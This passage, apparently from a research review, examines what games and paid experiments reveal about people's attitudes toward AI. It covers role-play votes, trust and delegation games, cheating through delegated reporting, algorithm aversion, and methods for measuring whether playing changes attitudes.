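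In October 2021, 103 pupils played in six sessions. Wana'Like won three sessions and tied with Eye'Wana in a fourth. Eye'Wana and Wana'Pass each won one of the other two. Wana'Like, the most successful product, uses AI only to make recommendations, while the others fine people or decide where they may go. The pupils liked Wana'Like for being less restrictive, but they also liked the discounts. The game cannot separate these two reasons, so the result does not show that the pupils wanted to limit the autonomy of AI.

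The session that Wana'Pass won shows how misleading a final vote can be.

| Round | Eye'Wana | Wana'Like | Wana'Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 13 |

After the first round, the over-60s argued that Wana'Pass was unfair to old people, and two teams each took a point away from it. The suburban team then warned that Wana'Like could manipulate its users. Wana'Like lost three points as a result, which left Eye'Wana in the lead. The technology enthusiasts and the environmentalists fiercely opposed Eye'Wana and realised they could stop it. The enthusiasts gave up on their favourite, Wana'Like, and moved all three of its points to Wana'Pass, while the environmentalists moved one.

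Adam and Lauradoux say the teams chose Wana'Pass, a pass based on medical data, more to block Eye'Wana than because they wanted it. Its final score of 13 of the 25 points could therefore be mistaken for majority support. The earlier rounds are a better record of what each team preferred.

No team could reject all three products. About 80 engineering students also played, and some complained that the products were unrealistic because "none was good". Adam and Lauradoux were pleased, since they wanted to teach that no AI is a perfect solution. But the scoring does not show the opinion that every product was bad, much as the Moral Machine does not show the opinion that a car should treat people equally.

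### The player's opinion or the role's

Pupils in Wafer City play roles, so a 16-year-old who awards points on behalf of pensioners shows, at best, what she thinks pensioners want. Adam and Lauradoux give the scores from two sessions, so readers can see how much the roles mattered. The table shows the points each team gave Eye'Wana, using the first round of the session described above.

| Team | Session won by Wana'Pass | Another session |
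|---|---|---|
| Over-60s | 4 | 3 |
| City-centre workers and shopkeepers | 3 | 4 |
| Suburban and rural residents | 1 | 1 |
| Environmentally minded young people | 0 | 0 |
| Technology enthusiasts | 0 | 2 |

Different pupils gave facial recognition similar scores when they had the same role, so the role seems to have largely determined whether a team supported it. The pattern is weaker for the other products (the suburban team gave Wana'Pass four points in one session and one point in the other), and two sessions are too few to measure the effect.

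Older research supports this. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on their assigned role. It also cites work by Babcock and colleagues, who found that role-players interpreted the same briefing material differently according to their role. This suggests that a role can change how players understand the facts as well as what they say in public.

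Roles don't completely hide what players think, though. Across the sessions, pupils paid far more attention to freedom and privacy than to whether a product would stop the epidemic. Adam and Lauradoux attribute this to the pupils' age, since teenagers often do not feel threatened by disease. If so, the pupils' own attitudes affected how they played. But Adam and Lauradoux admit that their instructions had not stressed effectiveness enough, and they later changed the instructions.

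The pupils expressed their personal opinions more clearly in the debriefing. One pupil said they opposed the COVID vaccine, and Adam and Lauradoux report that such statements came up only then, because players had to stick to their roles during the debate. They see this as an advantage, since it kept the debate calm and let pupils speak more freely. It probably is one for a teacher, but a researcher studying the pupils' attitudes would learn more from the debriefing than from the scores.

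Another solution is to have all the players act as themselves. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes such a game, meant to help software designers learn about people's moral values. Players first fill in a sheet with their personal details and a description of how they behave in groups. A researcher then leads them through eight scenarios and a final scene, and controls the other characters. Players no longer have to speak for a pensioner, but the story and the researcher's characters can still influence them. *Beyond Value Elicitation* acknowledges that such games have to deal with the gaming context's effect on decisions.

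A simpler design would keep the roles and ask all the players privately for their own opinions, once before they receive a role and once after the debriefing. The difference between a player's first answer and her vote in the game would show how much the role had shifted her position. Her second answer would show whether any of that shift remained after the game.

### When one person speaks for the group

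Voting in teams also hides individual opinions. The 103 pupils in Wafer City formed 30 teams of three or four, and each team submitted one set of scores. Four points for Eye'Wana could mean that everyone on the team liked it, or that one confident pupil persuaded the others. Statistically, the sample is closer to 30 than to 103, and even the teams were not independent, because they argued with each other between rounds.

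Prégent and Grinbaum ran 11 training sessions with ethics reviewers, engineers, policymakers and students. They noticed that beginners sometimes adopted the opinion of a more experienced person in their group, and tended to reach quick, polarised conclusions. They observed this informally and did not measure it, but the tendency to defer is familiar.

The mix of people affects the discussion even when nobody dominates. In the same sessions, participants with legal training quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers first considered whether the system was robust and safe. A council with two lawyers may therefore seem more worried about privacy than one with two engineers, whatever the other members think.

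Some games also reward confident speakers. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes *AI Ethics Dilemmas*, a card game by So and Kim in which players debate scenarios and compete to give the most persuasive ethical argument. This is good practice in reasoning, but a player who wants to win will choose the position she can defend best, which may not be the one she holds.

Avin and colleagues cite research by Duke and Geurts, who found that role-play can also reduce groupthink in political settings, where people otherwise discuss only the options that are easy to carry out or politically safe. This is plausible for Wafer City, where somebody always has to argue for the over-60s. But assigned roles guarantee disagreement only between teams, and a quiet pupil can still go along with the rest of her own team. A secret individual ballot before and after the discussion would help reduce this conformity.

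### Role-play for experts and officials

The game that Avin and colleagues describe, later named *Intelligence Rising*, looks similar, but its purpose is to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore how AI might develop over the coming years. By 2020 the team had tested it at more than 30 events of 3 to 70 participants.

One version has eight roles: the presidents of the United States and China, their defence ministers, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese technology company Tencent. In each turn the players negotiate and then take public and secret actions. They also assign a limited supply of AI talent to research projects, and dice determine whether the projects succeed.

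Players have to pursue the goals of their role. They should be realistic but not too cautious, and about one in ten of their actions should be something they think has only a 10% chance of happening. When a player acting as president starts a secret weapons programme, nobody should take it as her own opinion of military AI.

Playing a role is an advantage here because the aim is to predict what powerful people might do. Avin and colleagues cite a study in which both experts and novices forecast decisions in conflicts very poorly when they only imagined being in someone else's position. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other were much more accurate. To show how a defence minister would behave, players must be able to set aside their own views, which are what a study of public attitudes needs to observe.

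The preliminary results are about the game and its scenarios. Most players were interested in playing again, and their stories included espionage, secret research and the redistribution of wealth from AI. The paper does not treat these results as data on public opinion. Recruiting ordinary citizens would not produce such data either, because they would still be pursuing a president's goals.

### Reasons that a poll would miss

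The best argument for group games is that players have to explain themselves. In Wafer City, the over-60s supported Eye'Wana partly because it does not require a smartphone, while the shopkeepers thought it would treat everyone equally and be good for business. A poll would have counted both groups as supporters of facial recognition, yet a version of Wana'Like that worked without a smartphone might have persuaded the over-60s but not the shopkeepers.

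Discussion can also reveal what people take for granted. The pupils generally assumed that the products never made mistakes, so they ignored the harm errors could cause. Their scores therefore reflect their opinions of an AI that always works, as do the choices of the women in the Delft pregnancy story. A poll that asked only whether the pupils supported facial recognition would not have revealed this assumption.

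The pupils also thought that Eye'Wana and Wana'Pass were the most intrusive products, and worried less about Wana'Like, which collects their location and online activity. Adam and Lauradoux say that most of the pupils were either unaware of the surveillance already built into social media or resigned to it. Unaware pupils might object once it was explained to them, while resigned pupils already knew about it and had given up. Adam and Lauradoux do not say how many pupils were in each group.

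However, some of the arguments came straight from the game materials. According to their role card, the environmentalists demand guarantees before adopting new technology, and in the debate they demanded guarantees about data. The enthusiasts have little money, according to their card, and they praised Wana'Like for being free and offering discounts. The suburban team's warning about manipulation does not come from its role description, so the pupils may have thought of it themselves. But they could also have got the idea from the product sheets, each of which included a citizen's comment written to raise some first doubts.

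Interviews can also bring out people's reasons, as they did in Delft, without asking anyone to play a role. In a debate, though, participants have to answer someone who disagrees. The shopkeepers withdrew their only point from Wana'Pass after the over-60s called it unfair, because they wanted to keep their older customers. A neutral interviewer would not have put that argument to them. A survey would be needed to measure how many people find it convincing, and researchers could use the arguments from games like this one to write the answer options.

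## Money games in which players trust or delegate to AI

The pupils in Wafer City lost nothing if their council chose a bad product. Economists distrust choices like that, so they usually pay participants according to their decisions and the results. A player who hands an AI part of her earnings goes home with less if it keeps them, whereas someone who exaggerates her trust in AI to a pollster loses nothing. The player's choice is a revealed preference, though only about the small sum at stake.

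Many experiments collect a series of decisions and pay for only some of them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries and gave an AI information so that it could choose for them. One randomly selected set of decisions determined each person's bonus. Because any set could be selected, participants had a reason to choose and delegate sincerely every time.

Payment makes insincere answers costly, but it doesn't guarantee that people had a preference beforehand. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that gamblers reversed their preferences even while playing for money. People also give up money to be fair, to stay in control or to save effort, so a paid choice can have several explanations.

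### Sending money to a chatbot

*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes trust, in the economic sense, as voluntarily taking a risk because of what one believes about the other side. The trust game quantifies this. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States play one round of the game with an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The players first chatted with it for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food.

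Each player then received 100 points, which she could exchange for money. She chose how many points, x, to send to the AI, and the experimenters tripled that number. The AI returned y points, between 0 and 3x, so the player finished with 100 − x + y.

| Points sent | AI receives | Player's total if the AI returns half | Player's total if the AI returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
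| 60 | 180 | 40 + 90 = 130 | 40 |
| 100 | 300 | 150 | 0 |

A player who sends points breaks even if the AI returns a third of what it receives. The instructions told players that the AI's way of deciding was unknown and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. An AI that did only that would return nothing, because there was no second round for the player to punish it. Anyone who sent points therefore doubted this description or was willing to gamble. The amount sent also depends on a player's willingness to take risks, so two people with the same opinion of the AI might send 20 points and 80. Offering players a similar bet on a random draw would help separate trust from risk-taking.

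The team randomly varied how human the chatbot seemed. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and was warm toward the user. Players found it more humanlike and wrote more to it, but they sent it almost exactly as many points as they sent the least humanlike version. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

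Players also answered three questions about trust: how much they trusted the AI, whether they trusted its information, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. Across all six countries, the humanlike design did not significantly raise self-reported trust either. It did rise in Brazil, and in Japan it fell for the version that looked human but was not especially warm. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe no matching change in the points sent in either country. These country results are exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country.

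The two measures agreed on average, because neither changed, but they seem to have diverged in Brazil and Japan. The paper doesn't report whether the individuals who reported more trust also sent more points, which would be a more direct test. The data are public, so another researcher could check.

Even a clear gap would not prove that players misreported their trust. A player can believe a chatbot's cooking advice and still refuse to give money to a machine when she has just read that its goal is to keep the money.

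### Does stated trust predict use?

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares what people said with what the same people did. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. Players earned $10 plus a bonus that averaged $4.50 and depended on their trades. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, and decided on every turn whether to use it.

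| AI available | What it does | Share of offers made with it | Share who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Recommends a move, which the player can change | 54.9% | 44.0% |
| Coach | Comments on the player's own plan | 43.4% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | Makes the move without the player's approval | 48.5% | 19.3% |

The remaining 21.4% wanted no AI in another game.

Before playing, participants rated AI on ability, trustworthiness, insight and helpfulness. The average of these ratings correlated at about 0.25 with how often they used the AI, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in use (0.25 squared). Participants who rated AI more highly tended to use it more, but a person's rating was a weak predictor of how often they would use it.

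The experiment's design probably explains some of this gap. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, so some players in a hurry might have skipped an adviser they trusted. General ratings of AI are also an imprecise measure. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that an AI would be accurate were substantially more likely to delegate to it, though general trust in automation also predicted delegation. Researchers who want to predict behaviour should probably ask about a particular AI and task.

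The last two columns of the table also seem to conflict, because they record different choices. During the game, players let the Delegate make nearly half their offers when the only alternative was to do the work alone. Only 19.3% would choose the Delegate for another game, but that question also offered an Advisor. As in the Moral Machine, the result depends on the available options.

The preference for the Advisor fits survey findings. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked adults who had used AI about 45 possible tasks for it in daily life and work. Respondents often wanted the AI to do much of a task while a human kept some oversight or the final say. Most of the women in the Delft pregnancy story wanted a similar arrangement for choosing the delivery date.

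Zhu and colleagues argue that this desire for control costs people money, because groups earned the most when they had the Delegate. The evidence for that is weak, because the gain was no longer statistically significant once the team corrected for testing three kinds of AI, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. The team also chose not to tell players that the AI traded better than people, so those who kept control may have been cautious about an AI they knew little about.

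### Letting ChatGPT play

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested whether people let an AI act for them and how they treat someone who does. The main experiment had 2,905 participants, roughly representative of the United Kingdom in age, sex and education. They made decisions in five standard two-player games, with an early version of ChatGPT available to one player in each pair. The money always went to the two humans, even when ChatGPT made a decision.

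There were three sets of rules:

- **Random takeover.** ChatGPT replaced the supported player's decision half the time. Her partner made one decision for a human opponent and another for ChatGPT.
- **Open delegation.** The supported player chose whether to delegate. Her partner again made two decisions.
- **Hidden delegation.** The supported player chose whether to delegate, but her partner made a single decision without knowing who was playing.

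In three of the six treatments, participants could also personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency.

Participants delegated 38% of their decisions when their partner would know and 41% when the delegation was hidden. Personalisation made no difference. The rate varied much more between games. In the trust game, participants delegated more than half of their decisions about whether to send money. They delegated only about a quarter of their decisions in the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best if both cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly.

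Participants had reasons other than trust to delegate decisions to ChatGPT, so the 38% delegation rate does not show how often they trusted it. They had to write a short justification for each decision they made themselves but none for those they delegated, so delegating saved work. Dvorak and colleagues point this out, and add that a player might delegate to avoid blame for a selfish choice. Participants also had to guess what ChatGPT would do. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other, and this mostly benefited the partner.

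People treated ChatGPT worse than they treated humans in all five games.

| Decision | Toward a human | Toward ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Named the most popular planet when both players earned more by naming the same one | 69% | 60% |
| Average offer when dividing 10 units with a partner who could reject the split | 4.81 | 4.53 |

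*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites March's survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present.

Participants' stated views were consistent with their behaviour in this study. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated AI at 2.08 for trustworthiness and cooperation, and humans at 2.25. Those who thought AI was trustworthy also made less costly changes to their behaviour when facing it. This is some evidence that the paid choices reflected an attitude and were not just moves in an unfamiliar game.

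But the reaction disappeared when participants did not know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT. They behaved as they did toward humans, even though they expected other people to delegate. Perhaps distrust of AI affects behaviour only when people clearly know they are facing AI. The design may also have exaggerated the difference, because participants who knew when they faced ChatGPT made decisions for both cases side by side and could compare them. A group that faced only ChatGPT would show how much of the reaction remains without the comparison.

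### Cheating through a machine

People can delegate for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving effort or avoiding blame. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may be particularly reluctant to delegate morally consequential decisions, and that delegation can shift accountability. These tendencies could have opposite effects on how much people delegate.

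In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a die-roll game to study dishonesty when people delegate to AI. Participants in the United States saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, whatever the die had shown. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they controlled in one of three ways.

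| How participants reported | Honest participants (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each number | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

People cheated more when their instructions were vaguer. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a dial lets someone profit from a lie without spelling it out. The 15% honesty rate overstates the cheating, since only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest and people turning it at random would have scored 14%. However, the main findings held when the team analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

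In a second experiment, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever controls they had, although the team had expected more people to delegate when the controls made cheating easier to deny. The chance to cheat apparently didn't make people more likely to use the program, but it did affect what users asked it to do.

Later experiments had participants do a task themselves and also write instructions for a human and a machine to do it. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. In one of these experiments, a tax game, hiding income reduced a real donation to the Red Cross. Participants intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than human agents (82.9% compared with 85.0%).

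People delegated at about the same rate with all three controls, but the share of honest instructions ranged from three quarters to less than a fifth. A researcher who measured only the delegation rate would have missed most of the controls' effect.

### Trust in two advisers during a naval battle

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) used a simulated naval battle to collect data that could show how trust changes as an AI succeeds or fails, which a single paid choice cannot show. Each minute, the player decides how many of her five aircraft will defend her carrier and how many will attack the enemy's. Two AIs advise her, DefenseAI on defence and OffenseAI on attack. A game lasts up to seven minutes, and participants earned between $15 and $25 depending on their results.

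After each of six games, players rated their trust in each AI from 1 to 5. The 26 players in the analysis should have produced 312 ratings, but Parakh and Feigh do not report them, so readers cannot yet tell whether trust fell after a defeat or whether players followed the adviser they said they trusted.

Parakh and Feigh report how players changed their strategy, but not the ratings. After a bad result, players often delayed their attacks, although changing the timing of their defence would have helped more. The researchers interpret this as blaming the wrong AI. That is plausible, but a player might also delay an attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming OffenseAI. The ratings could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that their standard for a correct response came from the AI's own play and the strategies that happened to score best.

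The ratings would also need to be interpreted carefully, because the poorly trained AIs appeared only in the easy games, so players may have received the worst advice when they were winning. The AIs only gave advice, so the game measures willingness to follow a recommendation, unlike the simulated rides in Munich, where participants let a car drive.

### Hospitals, roads and governments

Most of these experiments had only a few dollars at stake and did not involve patients, passengers or citizens. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether the setting affects people's choices when the money stays the same. In 2020, 143 German students each imagined running one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide it. They knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time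 and the experts 60%. Success paid €4, so choosing the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and the experts €2.40.

| Service | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Driving passengers | 52% |
| Evaluating MRI scans | 54% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 45% |
| Matching people for dates | 75% |
| Selecting recipes | 61% |
| Forecasting the weather | 76% |

Overall, 51% of students chose the algorithm for the three serious services and 71% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people should take more care to pick the better option when more is at stake. Each service had only 22 to 25 students, so the figures for individual services are rough. Just before choosing, the students also rated how serious the situation was, which may have strengthened the effect.

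The scans and criminal files did not exist. The outcome depended on drawing a card from a pack of ten, with seven winning cards if the student chose the algorithm and six if the student chose the experts. Filiz and colleagues call choosing the experts irrational, but it cost a student only 40 cents on average, and the student may have been glad to pay that to say that doctors should read scans. If so, the choice expressed an attitude toward medical AI quite well, but it doesn't predict what the same student would do as a patient if the algorithm really offered better odds.

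The rates of delegation in money games are therefore poor estimates of delegation in medicine, transport or government, and rates from games with no story may be too high. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their results may not apply when people seek medical advice or support in a crisis. General patterns are more likely to carry over, such as people behaving differently when they know an AI is involved, or using vague instructions to ask for things they would not do themselves. These patterns still need to be tested with larger losses.

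Medicine comes closest to the trust game when a patient decides for herself, because she bears the risk. A doctor who delegates puts someone else at risk, and a passenger who lets a car drive also puts pedestrians at risk. Zhu and colleagues note that people who delegate at work, unlike anonymous players, may have to answer for the AI's mistakes. Government is furthest from these games, because officials can delegate decisions about people who object. Other people's choices affected the partners in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment and the Red Cross in the tax game, but neither had a say in whether an AI should be involved.

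An experiment could have players decide whether an AI should handle a stranger's earnings. Some players would first learn whether the stranger objected, and all would have to explain their decision to the stranger afterwards. Comparing these decisions with the ones players make about their own money would show how much their willingness to use the AI depends on whose money is at risk.

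## Whether playing changes the attitude

A player may have spent half an hour watching an AI work by the time she makes her last decision about it. If she lets it treat patients on the first simulated day but refuses on the tenth, the two choices cannot both reflect the attitude she had before playing. The first is probably closer to that attitude, unless she learned about AI in the game before making that choice. A researcher who records only the last choice, or adds up all ten, mixes her original attitude with the effect of playing.

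Games change attitudes, though usually not by much. *Video games and attitude change* (2023), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), found that narrative video games shifted players' stated attitudes toward a game's subject by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 59th percentile. Half of the pooled studies were at high risk of bias, so the true effect may be different.

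### A journalist investigates a hiring algorithm

*Exploring algorithmic bias through games* (Li, 2025) tested Echoes of Algorithm, a game made at Leiden University. The player is a journalist who investigates why a company keeps rejecting a highly qualified woman. A human resources manager tells the journalist that AI avoids human bias. An engineer explains the problems with the historical data and why deleting gender from it doesn't make the system fair. The chief executive admits nothing until the player presents the right evidence. The journalist concludes that people must take responsibility for the AI's decisions.

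Forty-two students answered a questionnaire just before and after playing. Four questions measured their concern about unfair algorithms on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.40 to 3.83. The biggest change was in their response to the statement "I trust algorithmic decisions more than human decisions because humans are more biased", which 36% disagreed with before the game and 67% disagreed with afterwards.

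The rise is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but it is hard to interpret because the manager in the game makes nearly the same argument as that statement, and the story proves the manager wrong. A student who disagreed with the statement afterwards may have changed her mind about algorithms, or she may have been repeating the lesson of the plot. Li also found that students were willing to question decisions made by AI alone (4.1 out of 5), but that question came only after the game, so it cannot show a change.

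Players' choices inside the game would reveal even less about their attitudes, because whatever they think of the algorithm, they have to build a case against it to finish the story.

### Three versions of a board game

Rambharos took more precautions in an experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Validating the effect of the persuasive game design principle simulation* (2019). In the game, four players with conflicting interests try to introduce truck platooning, in which trucks drive close together in automated convoys. They do well only if they cooperate and share information, and the experiment measured their attitudes toward doing both, not toward AI.

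Rambharos made three versions of the game, which differed only in a set of cards explaining what the players' decisions would mean for real trucks and roads. One version had no cards, one used them once, and one used them after every round. Twenty students rated cooperation and information sharing on nine-point scales before the game, right after it and about a week later. Rambharos also had them rate four other strategies, such as competition, to hide the purpose. He postponed the debriefing until after the last survey, because discussing the game can itself change attitudes.

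| Attitude to information sharing (average, 1 to 9) | Before | Right after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards every round (8 students) | 6.25 | 8.50 | 8.08 |
| Cards once (8 students) | 5.88 | 8.50 | 7.88 |
| No cards (4 students) | 6.49 | 8.58 | 7.67 |

The improvement was statistically significant only in the two versions with cards, but ratings also rose by about two points in the version without them. Only four students played that version, which is too few for the test to give a significant result. Four ratings that were equally likely to rise or fall would all move in the same direction 2 times in 16, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.125. Rambharos concluded that the data could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of the cards. In interviews, players gave other reasons for cooperating, including the small number of rounds and the setbacks they drew from another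 pile of cards.

The experiment's problems are more useful than its results. The four decoy strategies did not hide the purpose from everyone. One group cooperated from the first round, and Rambharos overheard a player say that the survey had mentioned these two strategies, so they should probably use them. Someone in that group also commented that a survey given in advance "has a great influence on the way you play the game". The plan was to send the survey at least three days ahead, but most students filled it in less than a day before playing.

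The week's delay was a good idea, because attitudes measured right after a game can overstate or understate its lasting effect. Kolek, Šisler and colleagues, in *Can video games change attitudes towards history*, tested a game about the expulsion of the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. Compared with a control group, players became more critical of the expulsion. The change in their specific views lasted, but the change in their general view faded. *The effect of a persuasive social impact game on affective learning* reports on 5,139 school students, some of whom played a game as a person on the verge of homelessness. The players' scores did not rise significantly right after the game, but an effect appeared three weeks later.

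### Reading that a computer could do the job

A game may change opinions about AI just by showing a computer doing a job that players had never associated with computers. In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) asked roughly 300 people recruited online whether humans or computers should make 18 kinds of decision, such as sentencing criminals or setting a car's following distance. Age and personality did not consistently predict the answers. Whether a human could overrule the computer also made no difference, which is surprising because many people in other studies want human oversight.

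In one survey, people who had heard of or experienced computers making a decision were more likely to prefer computers for it in 16 of the 18 cases. In a repeat of the survey, the link was significant in only seven. This correlation could arise because people who like computers pay more attention to what computers do, so the researchers also ran experiments.

Two experiments examined attitudes toward kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are a poor match swap donors with each other. Few participants knew much about these exchanges, and the average opinion on whether humans or computers should select the patients was close to the middle of the scale. The 177 participants gave their opinion, read a short article and answered again. Every version of the article explained how an exchange works and mentioned that either computers or humans could run one. Some versions added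 that computers already do this, that they are believed to have higher success rates, or both. On average, people moved 0.49 points toward computers on a five-point scale.

Participants also answered questions about five other decisions twice, and their answers changed significantly on only two, by roughly 0.2 points. Asking people a second time was therefore not enough to produce the larger shift, which makes the result more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after comparison. But the article made it obvious which answer interested the researchers, and an opinion people had barely formed was probably the easiest to change.

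Even the version of the article with no extra sentences produced a significant shift. Kramer and colleagues consider whether this was the "mere-exposure effect", people's tendency to like things more after encountering them. The article's diagram of three pairs trading donors may offer a simpler explanation. A reader who had imagined doctors weighing up deserving patients could now see a matching puzzle, which is an obvious job for a computer.

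In a further experiment with 154 people, adding one statement reversed the direction of the attitude change. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two versions. Some imagined hearing from a trusted authority that computers already coordinate kidney exchanges, and they moved 0.78 points toward computers. Others also read that there was not yet enough data to tell whether computers did it better, and they moved 0.29 points toward humans. An interactive story contains dozens of statements like this, and writers rarely test the effect of each one.

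Kramer and colleagues suggest that people may come to accept AI in important roles just because they see more of it. Their experiments don't quite show this, since participants read about computers but never watched one make a decision. Instruction and experience may have different effects. In *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), attitudes to AI improved from 3.43 to 3.70 in a group that received instruction. In a group that got hands-on experience, they rose by 0.13, which could be chance. These figures are a reason not to assume that playing with an AI changes minds more than reading about one, though they don't establish that instruction works better.

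### Showing how sure the AI is

The way a game displays an AI's advice can also affect trust. In *Trusting AI* (2025), 147 people chose moves in nine still scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football penalty game, with the help of what they believed was an AI. They saw each scene first with a plain prediction, such as one arrow for the path a ghost would probably take, and then with the AI's uncertainty shown, such as several arrows, with thicker ones for more likely paths. Each time, they rated their trust on a ten-point scale.

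The paper says that trust rose for 48% of participants and fell for 52%. The 52% must include people whose trust stayed the same, because it includes more than half of the participants with positive attitudes to AI (59 of 104), and the median change in that group was zero.

The average effect depended on what people thought of AI beforehand. Trust rose by 0.39 points among the 43 people with negative attitudes and by only 0.05 among the rest. If this is right, a game that shows uncertainty could make sceptics and enthusiasts look more alike than they were before playing. The finding about sceptics is tentative because another analysis in the same paper links positive attitudes to higher odds of a rise in trust. That seems to contradict the averages, and the paper does not reconcile the two.

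The display of uncertainty always came second, so the change in trust includes any effect of seeing the same scene twice. Showing the display first to half of the participants would have separated the two effects. The study also used no AI. The researchers made the predictions themselves and told participants that the predictions were about as reliable as a weather forecast or a film recommendation.

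### What a single group cannot rule out

When one group answers questions, plays a game and answers again, the game is only one possible reason for a change. Attitudes to AI also shift over time without any game, though hardly within half an hour. Three other explanations are more serious for a study like Li's:

- **Guessing what the researcher wants.** Someone who has just spent a game exposing a biased algorithm can easily tell which answers the researcher hopes for.
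- **Learning from the first questionnaire.** Before playing, Li's students rated the statement that algorithms "can replicate existing inequalities when trained on biased historical data". That is one of the main lessons of the game, so the questionnaire taught part of it and told students what to look for.
- **Regression to the mean.** People who score unusually low on a test have often been unlucky, and tend to score closer to the average next time.

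Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain the overall rise in Li's study, because Li did not pick students for their low scores. It may help explain why students who started lower gained more. The eight students who did not follow the news rose from an average of 3.28 to 4.03 on the fairness questions, while the other 34 rose from 3.43 to 3.78. With only eight people, a low first average could easily be partly due to chance.

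*Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) shows why a study needs a control group to tell whether an intervention caused an improvement. It tested whether interactive simulations improve people's knowledge of AI, not their attitude to it. On questions about diversity, the average score of people who used the simulations rose from 0.69 to 0.81, a clearly significant gain, but the average score of a basic control group also rose, from 0.63 to 0.71. Across all topics, the groups' final scores did not differ significantly after adjustment for starting scores.

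Li acknowledges that the study had no control group and recommends one for future studies. A control group that does nothing would not show whether the game works better than a leaflet with the same facts. Soekarjo and van Oostendorp reviewed the research on persuasive games in *Measuring Effectiveness of Persuasive Games Using an Informative Control Condition* and found that almost no study had made that comparison.

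### A design that separates measuring from persuading

Researchers can measure the effect of the first questionnaire by randomly assigning some people to skip it. *Solomon Four-Group design* describes the standard four-group arrangement. In an invented example, the average score before the game is 3.4.

| Invented data | Average score at the end |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire, then game | 3.9 |
| Questionnaire, no game | 3.5 |
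| No questionnaire, game | 3.7 |
| No questionnaire, no game | 3.4 |

If a study had only the first group, the game would appear to raise scores by 0.5. The last two groups show that the game alone raises them by 0.3 (3.7 − 3.4), and the second group shows that the questionnaire alone raises them by 0.1 (3.5 − 3.4). The remaining 0.1 comes from combining the two, as when Rambharos's players used the survey as a guide to the game.

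The groups that don't play the game need something else to do. *A Path Out* (2025) gave its comparison group a different game with similar mechanics and an unrelated subject. After 30 minutes, people who had played as a Syrian refugee showed less prejudice toward refugees than those who had played the other game.

In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote a story with an AI about how an event, such as a cyberattack on satellites, would affect their own lives. The study compared them with two other groups. One read a ready-made story on the same subject, which shows how much of the effect comes from the subject matter alone. The other wrote with the AI about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, which shows how much comes from the activity of writing.

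Among 894 people, those who wrote about the cyberattack supported satellite security more strongly than those who read the ready-made story (by 0.54 standard deviations) and those who wrote about something irrelevant (by 0.67). When Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a similar experiment on science funding, the differences were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could be due to chance. Nearly all the effect on attitudes came from people who knew little about science funding. If the same is true of AI, games will mostly affect the attitudes of players who started with hardly any opinion.

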